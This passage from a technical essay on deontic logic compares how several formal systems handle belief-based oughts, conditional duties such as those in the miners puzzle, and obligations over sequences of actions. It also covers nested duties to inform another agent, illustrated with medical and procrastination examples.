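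### When the agent has beliefs about the odds

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) later filled the gaps in dominance themselves, in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*. They give each agent a probability function over situations and define a doxastic (belief-based) ought. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible histories, each weighted by its probability given what the agent knows. An agent doxastically ought to see to it that φ if φ follows from every option with the highest expected value. Unlike Cignarale's rule, this one uses explicit probabilities and handles ties by requiring φ to follow from all the best options.

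Their example comes from the 1982 film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery. The anaesthetic is safe only on an empty stomach and is otherwise deadly. The patient ate a full meal an hour before admission, but the chart contains a mistake and the anaesthetist never finds out. She gives the anaesthetic and the patient dies. The values are:

| | Empty stomach | Full stomach |
|---|---|---|
| She gives the anaesthetic | 1 | −1 |
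| She refuses | 0 | 0 |

An empty stomach is nine times as likely as a full one by her lights. The three oughts then give three different results:

- Objectively she ought to refuse, since the patient has in fact eaten, but she doesn't know this.
- Subjectively she has no duty either way, because (1, −1) and (0, 0) don't dominate each other.
- Doxastically she ought to give the anaesthetic, which has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, against 0 for refusing. She knows that she has this duty.

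According to the paper, the third result and her ignorance of the meal are together a good reason to excuse her, although she caused the death.

These values favour going ahead because they treat a death as only as bad as a smooth start to an operation is good. Few patients would want an anaesthetist who accepts a one-in-ten chance of killing them. If death had a value of −9, the options would tie, and at −10 she ought to refuse. At −1,000, she ought to go ahead only if she thinks the chance of a full stomach is below about one in a thousand. That might be reasonable with a reliable chart, so the excuse can still work, but it depends on how far she was entitled to trust the chart. The model doesn't cover that question because it takes her probabilities as given.

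It also doesn't fit the story exactly. In this logic, to believe something is to give it probability 1, so at 90% she does not believe that the stomach is empty, although in the film she does. A conditional belief represents the chart instead: had she learned that the patient had not eaten, she would have been certain that she objectively ought to go ahead. What she "learns" in this sense can be false. A truthful announcement could not represent the chart, because announcing that the stomach is empty would delete the actual world, in which it is full.

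The doxastic ought can even contradict dominance. In the paper's modified example, giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 on an empty stomach and refusing is worth 1, while both are worth 0 on a full one, so giving it dominates. But suppose, for illustration, that the probability of an empty stomach is 10% given that she goes ahead and 90% given that she refuses. The expected values are then 0.2 and 0.9, so she doxastically ought to refuse. The calculation treats her choice as evidence about whether the stomach is empty, which her choice can't affect. Adding explicit probabilities to DAML would create the same problem.

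### What a condition does

The rescuers don't yet know where the miners are, but they would naturally think, "If the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A." Such a sentence has three readings in these logics.

**Narrowing the comparison.** In ⊙_i(φ|ψ), the condition ψ restricts which worlds we compare. Among the worlds in the rescuer's cell where the miners are in A, the best is the one where she blocks A and ten survive. So it is true that she ought to block A if the miners are in A, and likewise for B. But without a condition, as we have already seen, she ought to block one of the shafts.

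Silk (2014), in *Evidence Sensitivity in Weak Necessity Deontic Modals*, proves with his own example that changing the ranking won't help. Parents are driving an injured child to hospital in slow traffic. They could switch to another road that is faster when clear, but builders work on it every other day, and getting stuck could be fatal. It seems true both that they ought to stay on their current road and that if the other road is clear, they ought to switch.

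In the mine case, no fixed ranking can make "block neither" true along with both conditionals. Suppose the top-ranked worlds in the rescuer's cell are all ones where neither shaft is blocked. Take one of these worlds, and suppose the miners are in A there. If we discard the worlds where they are in B, this world is still among the best, because no world ranked above it before. She doesn't block A in it, so it is false that if the miners are in A, she ought to block A. If the miners are in B in the chosen world, the other conditional fails in the same way.

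Silk concludes that the ranking must depend on the information. DKCDL can do this in a limited way, since its norms may mention knowledge. Let the only norm be "if she knows where the miners are, she blocks that shaft, and otherwise she blocks neither". Before any report, the best worlds are those where both shafts stay open. Once she hears that the miners are in A, the ranking changes and she ought to block A. However, ⊙_i(block A|in A) is false before the report, because comparing only worlds where the miners are in A doesn't let her know that they are there. The norm also states the solution to the puzzle, so its writer must have worked that out beforehand.

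**The condition must hold afterwards.** In Cignarale's O_i(U,α|φ), the condition doesn't affect the averages. The formula amounts to "i ought to do α, and φ will hold once she has done it". Blocking A averages 5 and blocking neither averages 9, so O_i(U, block A|in A) is false. If anything, the operator suits a sentence like "even though the miners are in A, we ought to block neither". Silk notes that "we ought to stay put" can follow the condition that the road is clear only if the sentence includes a phrase such as "even if" or "still".

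Cignarale doesn't always read his conditions this way. In one example, a doctor can give a drug that scores 100 if the patient has no allergy and 0 if the patient does, or one that scores 40 either way. She doesn't know whether the patient is allergic, so the first drug averages 50 and she ought to give it. Cignarale adds that she ought to give the second drug on the condition that the patient is allergic. By his definition this is false, since 40 is less than 50. It becomes true only if she learns that the patient is allergic, which lowers the first drug's average to 0.

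**Announcing the condition first.** On the third reading, we update the model with "the miners are in A" and then evaluate what the rescuer ought to do. As with the lookout's report, blocking A now scores highest, so the conditional is true, and so is its counterpart for B. Without an announcement, she still ought to block neither. After the announcement, under all four rules she ought to block A. This is the only one of the three readings that gives all the intuitive verdicts when actions are scored by averages, but it can't handle Moore sentences as conditions, such as "if the miners are in A and we don't know it".

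### An argument against modus ponens

Kolodny and MacFarlane built a paradox from these sentences:

1. We ought to block neither shaft.
2. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A.
3. If the miners are in B, we ought to block B.
4. The miners are in A or in B.
5. So either we ought to block A or we ought to block B.

All of the first four seem true, and the fifth contradicts the first. They work through the usual escapes before offering their own.

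We could reject 1 and say that people ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts. But that "ought" is useless to the rescuers, who should leave both shafts open even though they know this isn't the best option in light of all the facts. Or we could reject 2 and 3 and accept only "if we *know* that the miners are in A, we ought to block A". This makes advice hard to understand. When a rescuer says she ought to leave both shafts open, somebody with more information can reply, "No, you ought to block A." He is disagreeing with her, but their disagreement isn't about what follows from her own information.

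Kolodny and MacFarlane argue that giving "ought" an objective and a subjective sense, as stit logic does, isn't enough. They imagine a second adviser, who doesn't know where the miners are but understands how the water will flow. He can see that leaving both shafts open will save everyone if they are in A and drown everyone if they are in B, that blocking B will do the reverse, and that blocking A will cost one life either way. He too says, "No, you ought to block A." Blocking A is the best action given what *he* knows, but not given all the facts or given what the rescuer knows. An epistemic logic can represent this because the adviser has his own information cell, in which blocking A averages 9 and the other actions average 5. But Cignarale's operator takes the options and the information from the same agent, so it would need a second subscript.

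Another way to avoid line 5 is to read 2 as "it ought to be that if the miners are in A, we block A". But in every ideal world that the rescuers consider possible, the miners are in A or in B and one shaft is blocked. So the rescuers ought to block a shaft, which is just as bad a conclusion and the same one ⊙_i gives. A special operator for conditional duties, like Hansson's, gives the same result if the ranking is fixed. Kolodny and MacFarlane also find such an operator linguistically implausible, because every known language builds these sentences from an ordinary "if" and an ordinary "ought", which would be a strange coincidence if the combination were an idiom.

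They conclude that modus ponens, the step from "if φ, then ψ" and φ to ψ, is invalid for conditionals like these. On their account, a sentence is true relative to a world and a body of information, and "if φ" removes the worlds where φ is false from that information before we evaluate the rest. When φ states a plain fact, this is the announcement reading. Suppose the miners are in A. Then conditional 2 and its condition are both true, but "we ought to block A" is false, because the rescuers' actual information still includes worlds where the miners are in B.

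They support this with an older example by Vann McGee, about the 1980 American election. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will, since they were the two Republicans in the race. A Republican did win. But it was not true that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because the Democrat, Carter, was far more likely to win than Anderson.

The proposal still allows modus ponens in two kinds of cases. Kolodny and MacFarlane show that it never fails when the premises are known, and that it is also safe when the conclusion doesn't depend on information, as in "if the miners are in A, they have a jackhammer". The first result matches the epistemic detachment that Grossi and colleagues proved for ⊙_i. That result also holds for the averages, because announcing a plain fact that the rescuer already knows removes no world from her cell.

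Willer (2012), in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, replies that we can avoid the paradox and keep modus ponens. Kolodny and MacFarlane test every line of an argument against the same information, whereas Willer lets each premise change the information before we evaluate the next line. Once we accept that the miners are in A, the information places them there, so "we ought to block A" follows from 2 after all.

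Willer gives up monotonicity, the principle that adding a premise never destroys a conclusion. "It is not the case that we ought to block A" follows from itself, but no longer follows once we add that the miners are in A. This blocks a simpler version of the paradox, in which the rescuers start from 2 and the premise that they have no duty to block A, and infer that the miners are not in A. That inference should fail, because the rescuers shouldn't be able to work out where the miners are by reasoning about duties. Reasoning by cases also fails under Willer's definition. Line 5 follows if we add that the miners are in A, and also if we add that they are in B, but it doesn't follow from 4, which gives the rescuers no new information.

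The two accounts agree about which of the five sentences are true but differ over what makes an argument valid. In a dynamic logic we have little need to choose between them, because the language includes announcements and can express whether a duty holds before or after one. Charlow (2013), in *What we know and what to do*, argues that rejecting modus ponens misses the point of the puzzle, and that we need to rethink how information bears on what is best. Silk's proof supports him because it doesn't use modus ponens. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) instead makes "ought" depend on how the context divides up the possibilities, but modus ponens fails on that account too.

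Carr's *The If P, Ought P Problem* raises a complication that also affects the announcement reading. In the terms used here, the information in a conditional duty determines both which worlds we compare and how we rank them. Kolodny and MacFarlane make these vary together, whereas Carr lets them vary separately. We saw the difference with the norm about knowing where the miners are. Narrowing the comparison to shaft A changed which worlds we compared but not how we ranked them, while an announcement changed both.

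On Willer's account, the order of the premises also matters. Suppose we accept 2, then that it is not the case that we ought to block A, and then that the miners are in A. Each can be true when we reach it. If we swap the last two, they can't all be true, because we have already accepted that the miners are in A when we reach the denial.

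## Evaluating obligations after several actions

So far, each agent has made one choice, sometimes after hearing a report. Most choices lead to further choices, so an action may look right on its own but wrong as part of a plan, or the other way round. To compare the two judgments, we first need to calculate how a sequence of events changes a model.

### Two updates or one

Suppose the action model U describes the first event and U′ the second. We can update the Kripke model M twice, which gives (M ⊗ U) ⊗ U′. Or we can merge the two action models into their composition, U ∘ U′, and update once. Cignarale takes over the standard definition:

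- The events of U ∘ U′ are pairs α;β, meaning "α, then β".
- An agent cannot tell α;β from α′;β′ exactly when she can tell neither α from α′ nor β from β′.
- The precondition of α;β is ⟨U,α⟩pre(β), which means that α can happen now and that β can happen after it.

The precondition has to account for the first event's effects because they may change whether the second event is possible. In the earlier two-world model, Sam is ill at w and well at v, and Uma can't tell which world is actual. Ann can announce s, "Sam is ill", or m, "Sam is ill and Uma doesn't know it".

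Suppose Ann announces m first. Since m is true only at w, the first update leaves the single world (w, m), where Uma knows that Sam is ill. Since s is true there, Ann can then announce it, and the second update leaves ((w, m), s). If the two announcements are instead composed into the single action m;s, its precondition is true at w and false at v, so one update leaves (w, m;s). Either way, one world remains, where Sam is ill and Uma knows it, and the results differ only in that world's name.

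In the opposite order, s informs Uma, which makes the precondition of m false. The precondition of s;m is therefore false at both worlds, so the sequence cannot happen. If we had just joined the two preconditions with "and", the resulting formula would be true at w in either order, and the composition would allow a sequence that Ann cannot carry out.

The two routes agree in general. A world v survives both updates if α can happen at v and β can happen at (v, α), and the composed precondition requires the same two conditions. So ⟨U,α⟩⟨U′,β⟩φ is equivalent to ⟨U ∘ U′, α;β⟩φ.

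An event can also affect a later one by changing facts, as when Uma has to unlock a cabinet before she can take a drug from it. According to *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change*, if the second event changes a proposition, we evaluate the postcondition for that proposition in the situation after the first event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of flipping a light switch twice. The second flip reverses the value set by the first, so the composed event leaves the light as it was.

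DAML has no postconditions, and the preconditions in Cignarale's worked examples state plain facts. This makes ⟨U,α⟩pre(β) equivalent to pre(α) ∧ pre(β), so the same worlds survive in either order. The order of actions can matter in DAML only if some precondition depends on what agents know.

### Duties now, later and over a whole plan

A standard example from ethics, which Holly Smith devised in 1978, shows how duties over time can diverge. Professor Procrastinate's student asks her for comments on a paper before a job talk. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the student gets a first-rate job if the professor agrees and does the work. If the professor declines, the student gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If the professor agrees but doesn't do the work, the student gets no job.

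Let these outcomes be worth 9, 5 and 0. Today's menu, U, contains "agree" and "decline". Next week's menu, U′, contains "work" and "idle". If she has declined, it makes no difference whether she works or idles.

| | Works next week | Idles next week | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines today | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Agrees today | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

In DAML this takes four worlds, one for each plan, and she considers all four possible. We can now ask three questions. (As before, an ought depends only on the averages and not on the world of evaluation.)

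- **What ought she to do now?** O_i(U, decline|⊤) is true, because declining averages 5 and agreeing 4.5.
- **What ought she to do later?** ⟨U, agree⟩O_i(U′, work|⊤) is true at the worlds where she agrees. Once she has agreed, working is worth 9 and idling 0. For a duty that arises after two steps, we write ⟨U ∘ U′, α;β⟩O_i(U″, γ|⊤), where U″ is the third menu.
- **Which whole plan ought she to carry out?** O_i(U ∘ U′, agree;work|⊤) is true, because that plan is worth 9 and no other is worth more than 5.

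So she ought to decline, and she also ought to carry out a plan that begins with agreeing. She is uncertain only about her own later choice, which the averages treat as a matter of chance. If the probability that she works after agreeing is p, agreeing is worth 9p, which is more than 5 when p is above 5/9. DAML fixes p at one half because the model has one world for each follow-up. The comparison of whole plans doesn't depend on p, since each plan leaves a single world.

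Cignarale isn't consistent about which sequences to compare. His definition compares all four plans when applied to the composed menu. But in his example of a sequence, where a second agent takes the second step, he compares the sequence only with one that starts with the same action. By that test, "decline, then work" would also be obligatory, because it ties with "decline, then idle". His axiom for nested duties, R6, depends on which test he means.

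The other rules give different answers about today's choice. The best history is the one where she agrees and works, so she knows that agreeing is good in the sense of Pacuit and colleagues, and she ought to agree. DKCDL also implies that she ought to agree, because that history is the best world in her information cell. Dominance does not determine what she ought to do, since agreeing may lead to more than 5 or to less.

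### Whether her own future failings count

Moral philosophers usually discuss a version of the case with less uncertainty, in which Procrastinate could do the work after agreeing but wouldn't. Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she can perform over the rest of her life. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because what would happen if she declined is better than what would happen if she agreed.

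In the table, agreeing is worth 9 to a possibilist and 0 to an actualist. DAML's value of 4.5 matches neither view, and DAML gives the same verdict as actualism here only because of the particular values in the table. If a finished set of comments were worth 11, agreeing would average 5.5, and under DAML she ought to agree even if everyone else were sure that she would idle.

The main argument for actualism is that acting on the possibilist's verdict leads to the worst outcome. Possibilists have to say that she ought to agree even if the consequences of breaking her word would be terrible. A friend who knew her well would surely advise her to decline. Christopher Woodard adds a case about self-interest, in which Smith is afraid of flying and would not board the plane. It seems plain that Smith shouldn't buy the ticket, even though the trip would do him good.

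Possibilists reply that advice can be good without being true. Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what we tell him. If lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right. Possibilists can also accept that Procrastinate has a conditional duty to decline, given that she would not do the work.

Possibilists' main argument against actualism is that it lets people escape duties by having a bad character. In an extreme case from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today, which is hard to accept. Possibilism can also be too lenient. Suppose Andy could give money to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight reading Peter Singer or playing video games, but will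 give only if he reads. Both plans that end with a gift are equally good, so possibilism permits him to play games, even though he will then give nothing.

DKCDL can express the possibilist's conditional duty. Let ψ be "if she agrees, she idles", which is false only at the world where she agrees and works. Both ⊙_i(agree|⊤) and ⊙_i(decline|ψ) are true. By epistemic detachment, if she knows ψ, then ⊙_i(decline|⊤) is true instead of ⊙_i(agree|⊤). DKCDL therefore moves from the possibilist's verdict to the actualist's as soon as she is certain that she would fail. But the model then contains no world where she agrees and works, just as if she were too ill to do it. It therefore can't distinguish cases where she won't work from cases where she can't, which is the distinction the possibilist's objection relies on.

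Some philosophers take a middle position called securitism, on which her future failing counts only if she can't do anything now to prevent it. She ought to agree if a firm resolution today would get her to do the work, and decline if she would idle whatever she resolved. Representing this would require adding another action to today's options, such as "agree and resolve to work", with its own consequences.

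Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, whose 1986 paper is the classic defence of actualism, accept both of the duties that Procrastinate has in DAML. She ought to decline when the options are today's two actions, and she ought to agree and do the work when the options are the two-step plans. Jackson and Pargetter see no contradiction, because the duties concern different sets of options. DAML's notation fits their view well, since each formula specifies its set of options. But accepting both duties means giving up a principle that holds in most deontic logics, that anyone who ought to do both A and B ought to do A. The principle holds for DKCDL's ⊙_i, because if A and B are both true in all the best worlds, A is true in all of them.

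Jackson and Pargetter add that Procrastinate can still do everything she ought. If she agreed and did the work, it would be false that she would idle after agreeing, and so she would never have had a duty to decline. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, objects that this defence fails if her idling is only very likely. Even if she did the work, it would still be true that, when she agreed, she was very likely to idle.

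The objection also applies to DAML. The averages of 5 and 4.5 don't depend on what she goes on to do, so if she agrees, she breaks the duty to decline, and if she declines, she breaks the duty to carry out the best plan. The post proposes that only single acts can be duties, because nobody can perform a sequence all at once. On this view, agreeing and then doing the work would merely be *desirable*. To adopt this in DAML, we could read O_i(U ∘ U′, α;β|⊤) as a ranking of plans and treat only the formula with today's menu as expressing a duty.

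That removes the conflict, but today's duty now depends entirely on the average, so the coin-toss assumption matters more. A better model would need probabilities for her later choices. A companion post, *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), similarly distinguishes the substantive mistake of ignoring how she would really behave from disagreement over which options to compare, which is largely about what we mean by "ought I to do this?".

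### From updates to histories

Pacuit and colleagues had already modelled sequences of events, with agents comparing histories. *Merging Frameworks for Interaction* (van Benthem, Gerbrandy and colleagues, 2008) shows how this model relates to repeated updates. After n updates, each world is a history consisting of an initial world followed by n events. If we collect the worlds from every stage and link each one to its possible continuations, we get a tree for each initial world.

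We can rebuild the doctor's case in this way with one action model, applied at every tick of the clock:

| Event | Precondition | What it makes true |
|---|---|---|
| v: Sam vomits | he hasn't vomited yet | he has vomited |
| m: Ann tells Uma | he has vomited, and Ann hasn't told her yet | Ann has told her |
| r: Uma treats Sam or offers to | she hasn't done so yet | she has done so |
| c: the clock ticks | none | nothing |

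Uma can't tell v from c, but she can tell m and r from every other action. We start with one world, where nothing has happened. The first update gives three worlds: v, c and r. The second gives eight: vc, vm, vr, cv, cc, cr, rv and rc. Uma's information cells are {vc, cv, cc}, {vm}, {vr, cr} and {rv, rc}, the same as in the history model. The precondition of m now rules out cm, which the protocol ruled out before.

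Every tree that comes from repeated updates has certain properties:

- **Synchronicity.** If an agent can't tell two histories apart, they have the same length.
- **Perfect recall.** If she can't tell two histories apart now, she couldn't tell them apart one event ago. So she never forgets a distinction.
- **No miracles.** Suppose she can't tell two histories apart, and two events follow that she has failed to tell apart elsewhere at the same stage. Then she still can't tell the longer histories apart. So she learns only from events that look different to her.

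After a product update, an agent can't tell two new worlds apart if and only if it couldn't tell apart the old worlds they came from and can't tell apart the actions that produced them. The "only if" direction is perfect recall, and the "if" direction is the absence of miracles.

Van Benthem and colleagues also proved a converse: a history model with these properties comes from some sequence of updates if two further conditions hold. Whether an event can happen must depend only on facts and knowledge that formulas can describe, and at each stage only finitely many histories may allow any given event. Their basic version also requires that events leave facts unchanged, but they note that we can drop this requirement if we allow postconditions. The model of Pacuit and colleagues has the three properties because their agents share a clock, keep a full record of what they see, and always see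 or miss the same kinds of event. In the doctor's case, we met the condition about formulas by adding propositions that record who has done what.

Everything the history model contains about knowledge can carry over to action models. Duties are harder to carry over because they depend on infinite continuations, whereas an operator like ⟨U,e⟩ moves one step ahead. One solution is to add temporal operators that cover all later stages. Another is to set a deadline and assign values to the worlds at that point.

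Suppose the deadline is three ticks and the original values still apply. After vm, the possible continuations are vmr, worth 1, and vmc, worth 0, so r is good and Uma has a duty to treat Sam. After vc, r is also good, but Uma has no duty because she can't rule out cc, whose best continuation is ccc, worth 2. These are the verdicts that Pacuit and colleagues wanted. The deadline also prevents Uma from putting off the treatment forever.

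We need the whole tree because we compare the continuations of each past separately. If we instead pooled the continuations of vc, cv and cc, as DKCDL does with the worlds in a cell, ccc would be the only best one, and we would conclude that Uma ought to leave Sam alone.

Histories can also reflect restrictions on events that preconditions alone may leave out. Van Benthem and colleagues use a protocol to restrict which sequences of events may occur. For example, politeness may forbid saying everything at once. A protocol can therefore forbid an announcement even if it is true. In ordinary announcement logic, announcing P and then Q has the same effect as a single announcement that P is true and that Q will be true after P is announced. Under a protocol this equivalence can fail, because the two short announcements may be allowed while the long one is forbidden. Similarly, composition lets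 us calculate the effect of two steps in one update, but this doesn't mean that an agent can take both steps at once.

### Acting at the same time

Neither Pacuit and colleagues nor Cignarale allows two agents to act at the same moment. To allow this, we would have to make each event a combination of actions, one for each agent. An agent could tell two combinations apart only if her own action differed between them. Her option would then be a set of combinations, and its average would depend on what the others might do. The combinations would also need their own preconditions, because Uma and Rebecca may each be able to take the last dose of a drug, but they can't both take it.

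Equal weights would be a poor guide here, as the Genovese case shows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one call to the police is worth 10, several calls are worth 9 because they tie up the line, and no call is worth 0. With two neighbours, calling averages (10 + 9)/2 = 9.5 and not calling averages (0 + 10)/2 = 5, so each of them ought to call.

Now suppose there are n other neighbours, and every combination of their choices has equal weight. Calling gains 10 in the one combination where nobody else calls, loses 1 in each of the n combinations where exactly one other person calls, and makes no difference in the rest. So each neighbour ought to call if n is less than 10, and ought not to call if n is more than 10. With 38 neighbours in total, n is 37, so nobody calls if they all do what they ought. The averages treat the other 37 neighbours' choices as independent coin tosses, although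 all of them are in the same position and would reach the same conclusion.

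## Obligations about what other agents know and ought to do

The neighbours' averages were wrong because they were calculated as if other people decided by coin toss. The same problem arises when one person has information that another must act on, because whether the first ought to share it depends on what the second would do with it.

Cignarale's two-agent example adds a colleague to the case of the two drugs and the possible allergy. Drug d works if and only if the patient is not allergic, and drug d′ works 40% of the time either way. Alice chooses the drug without knowing whether the patient is allergic. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic, and also knows that Alice thinks neither of them knows whether the patient is.

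### Three kinds of nested obligation

Let A stand for "the patient is allergic to d", and let the subscripts a and b stand for Alice and Bethany. Bethany's menu U contains "tell" and "silent", and Alice's menu U′ contains "give d" and "give d′". One agent's duty or knowledge can now occur inside a formula about the other in three ways:

- K_b O_a(U′, give d′|⊤): Bethany knows that Alice ought to give d′.
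- O_b(U, tell|K_a A): Bethany ought to bring it about, by telling her, that Alice knows of the allergy.
- O_b(U, tell|O_a(U′, give d′|⊤)): Bethany ought to act so that Alice comes to have a duty to give d′.

The first formula puts no duty on Bethany, since any bystander can know what Alice ought to do. The second and third can each hold without the other. If Alice already thought an allergy more than 60% likely, d would average less than 40 and she ought to give d′ anyway, so the news would change her knowledge but not her duty. If Bethany instead hid the last dose of d, Alice would have a duty to give d′ without knowing about the allergy.

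The other logics can express some of this. In the notation of Pacuit and colleagues, K_Rebecca B_Uma G(d) means that the nurse Rebecca knows Uma has a default duty to give the usual drug. Expressing Ann's duty to give Uma a duty takes two formulas. K_Ann G(m) means that Ann ought to send her message m, and K_Ann [m]K_Uma G(r) means that Ann knows Uma will have a duty to treat Sam after Ann sends m.

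DKCDL handles the first kind well. Grossi and colleagues use it to express that Fumio doesn't know that Chiyo ought to bet on heads. But it handles nested obligations badly. Before Ann shouts in the street, she knows that Uma has no duty to treat Sam. In DKCDL, everything an agent knows counts as obligatory, so ⊙_Ann(¬⊙_Uma(p|⊤)|⊤) is true, meaning that given what Ann knows, it ought to be that Uma has no duty to treat him. We wanted a duty for Ann to shout, but DKCDL has no formula for that because its obligations attach to propositions, not events.

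On one view, that formula isn't an obligation. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, proposes that an obligation operator must take an agentive sentence, which is one we can paraphrase as "agent i sees to it that φ". The formula fails this requirement because Uma's lack of a duty is not something Ann does. "Ann ought to see to it that Uma ought to treat Sam" meets it. "Parking on highways ought to be forbidden", a sentence Ruth Barcan Marcus discussed in 1966, also meets it if we paraphrase it as "Somebody, presumably a legislator, ought to see to it that drivers have a duty not to park there".

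In Belnap's version of "sees to it that", an agent has seen to it that φ if an earlier choice of hers guaranteed φ and φ could still have turned out false when she made that choice. By this test, Ann's message does give Uma her duty, because Uma has the duty whenever Ann sends the message and would have lacked it if nobody had told her. If Uma had already heard the news from someone else, Ann's message would not have given her the duty.

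DAML satisfies only the first half of this test. Its condition φ must hold after the action, but it might have held anyway. If telling scores highest, O_b(U, tell|A) is true, although Bethany does nothing to make the patient allergic. To express that she *brings it about* that Alice knows, we must add ⟨U, silent⟩¬K_a A, which means that Alice would not know if Bethany kept quiet.

### The duty to inform in DAML

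Cignarale's model has six worlds, labelled here for reference. The last column shows which agents consider each world possible when x1 or x2 is actual.

| World | Allergic? | Drug given | Value | Considered possible by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | yes | d | 0 | Bethany |
| x2 | yes | d′ | 40 | Bethany |
| y1 | yes | d | 0 | Alice |
| y2 | yes | d′ | 40 | Alice |
| y3 | no | d | 100 | Alice |
| y4 | no | d′ | 40 | Alice |

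The y-worlds represent the situation as Alice believes it to be, with both women ignorant. She is wrong about Bethany, so the model is KD45 rather than S5.

Bethany can tell Alice about the allergy only if there is one, so telling has the precondition A. Silence has the precondition ⊤. If Bethany stays silent, all four y-worlds remain. Alice's averages are again 50 for d and 40 for d′, so she ought to give d, even though d won't help this patient. If Bethany tells her, y3 and y4 disappear. Giving d then averages 0 and giving d′ still averages 40, so she ought to give d′.

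The formula that is meant to capture Bethany's duty is

O_b(U, tell|O_a(U′, give d′|K_a A)).

Cignarale evaluates it at x2, where it unfolds into five clauses:

1. Bethany can tell Alice, because the patient is allergic.
2. After that, Alice can give d′.
3. After both actions, Alice knows that the patient is allergic.
4. Once Alice has heard the news, none of her actions averages more than giving d′.
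5. None of Bethany's actions averages more than telling.

He calculates that all five are true. He adds that the corresponding formula for silence is false, because Alice would not know of the allergy. Clauses 2, 3 and 5 cause problems when we apply the definitions as printed.

### Whose worlds count

Clause 2 brings back the problem with the world of evaluation. The precondition of giving d′ is that the patient gets d′, which is true at x2 but false at x1, so the whole formula is false at x1. Bethany considers both worlds possible, so she doesn't know that she ought to tell Alice. She has the duty only if Alice will in fact choose the right drug.

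Clause 3 has a different fault. By the printed definition, we evaluate Bethany's ought, including its condition, inside Bethany's submodel, which contains only x1 and x2. At those worlds Alice considers only the y-worlds possible, and the submodel excludes them. She therefore has no worlds left to consider, so K_a φ is true for every φ. Even before Bethany says anything, Alice counts as knowing both that the patient is allergic and that the patient is not.

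It follows, absurdly, that O_b(U, silent|K_a A) is true at both x-worlds, because silence scores as high as telling, as the next part shows. The formula means that Bethany ought to stay silent, and Alice will then know of the allergy. The nested formula also fails, because Alice's averages are undefined when she has no worlds to average.

Alice's false belief makes the problem worse but doesn't cause it. The problem also arises in a simpler S5 model with one world for each combination of allergy and drug, where Bethany can tell whether the patient is allergic and Alice can't. Bethany's submodel contains the two worlds with an allergy. If we restrict Alice to those two, she knows that the patient is allergic, because this deletes the worlds that made her unsure.

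Cignarale avoids this result in his calculation by switching to Alice's submodel for clause 3, but his truth definition doesn't provide for the switch. Alice's submodel also contains only y-worlds, so it doesn't include x2, the world at which he evaluates the clause.

The repair is to use the full model for questions of truth and an agent's cell only for averaging. Combined with the earlier repair for the world of evaluation, it gives this definition. O_i(U,α|φ) is true at w if and only if:

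- at w, agent i considers possible at least one world where the precondition of α is true;
- no other action in U has a higher average over the worlds i would consider possible after it;
- φ is true, in the full updated model M ⊗ U, at every world i would consider possible after α.

In DKCDL, Grossi and colleagues use an agent's information cell to pick out her best worlds, but they check whether φ is true at those worlds in the whole model. Evaluating a formula about Fumio's knowledge of Chiyo's duty therefore never removes worlds that matter to Chiyo.

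Under the repaired definition, Alice still considers y3 and y4 possible after Bethany stays silent, so K_a A is false, as it should be. After Bethany tells her, K_a A is true and Alice ought to give d′, whether x1 or x2 is actual. Bethany can now know all of this in advance.

The inner condition K_a A is also unnecessary. If Bethany stays silent, Alice has no duty to give d′ anyway, because 40 is less than 50. The simpler formula O_b(U, tell|O_a(U′, give d′|⊤)), the third kind above, is therefore sufficient.

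Cignarale also says Bethany knows that Alice ought to give d′ if the patient is allergic, O_a(U′, give d′|A). As we saw when comparing readings of "if", that formula is false by his definition. It and Alice's duty to give d could both hold only if the drugs tied, for instance if d′ worked half the time. Bethany only needs to know that Alice ought to give d′ *after hearing the news*, ⟨U, tell⟩O_a(U′, give d′|⊤), and she does know this.

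### Why Bethany's own options tie

Clause 5 still holds after the repair, but only because telling and silence score the same. Bethany considers x1 and x2 possible after either action, so her average is (0 + 40)/2 = 20 in both cases. Cignarale writes that telling scores at least as high as silence, which is true, but the converse is also true.

Because a tie is enough for an obligation in DAML, Bethany ought to tell Alice and ought to stay silent. The long formula singles out telling only through its condition, which describes what will be true of Alice afterwards. We can write an equally true formula for the other option:

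O_b(U, silent|O_a(U′, give d|⊤)).

Bethany ought to stay silent, after which Alice ought to give the drug that won't work. Nothing in the definitions makes the first formula a better guide for Bethany than the second. If we required the obligatory action to be strictly better than all the others, as suggested earlier for ties, she would have no duty to tell Alice.

The tie arises because Bethany's averages don't account for the effect of the news. Telling Alice changes what she ought to do, but x1 and x2 keep equal weight, as if she were no more likely to give d′ after hearing about the allergy than before. DAML treated Professor Procrastinate's later choice in the same way. It's debatable there whether an agent should count her own future failings, since avoiding them is up to her. But Bethany can't choose for Alice, so she has to predict what Alice will do.

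Suppose she expects Alice to do what Alice ought. We can then work backwards, a method that game theorists call backward induction:

1. For each of Bethany's actions, find out what Alice ought to do afterwards, using Alice's own information.
2. Of the worlds Bethany would consider possible after that action, keep only those where Alice does it.
3. Average the values of the worlds that are left, and compare Bethany's actions.

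If Bethany tells Alice, Alice gives d′, which leaves only x2, with a value of 40. If Bethany stays silent, Alice gives d, which leaves only x1, with a value of 0. So Bethany ought to tell her. Cignarale remarks that his final model can be seen as a game tree but leaves the connection with game theory to later work, even though his example needs that connection to reach this conclusion.

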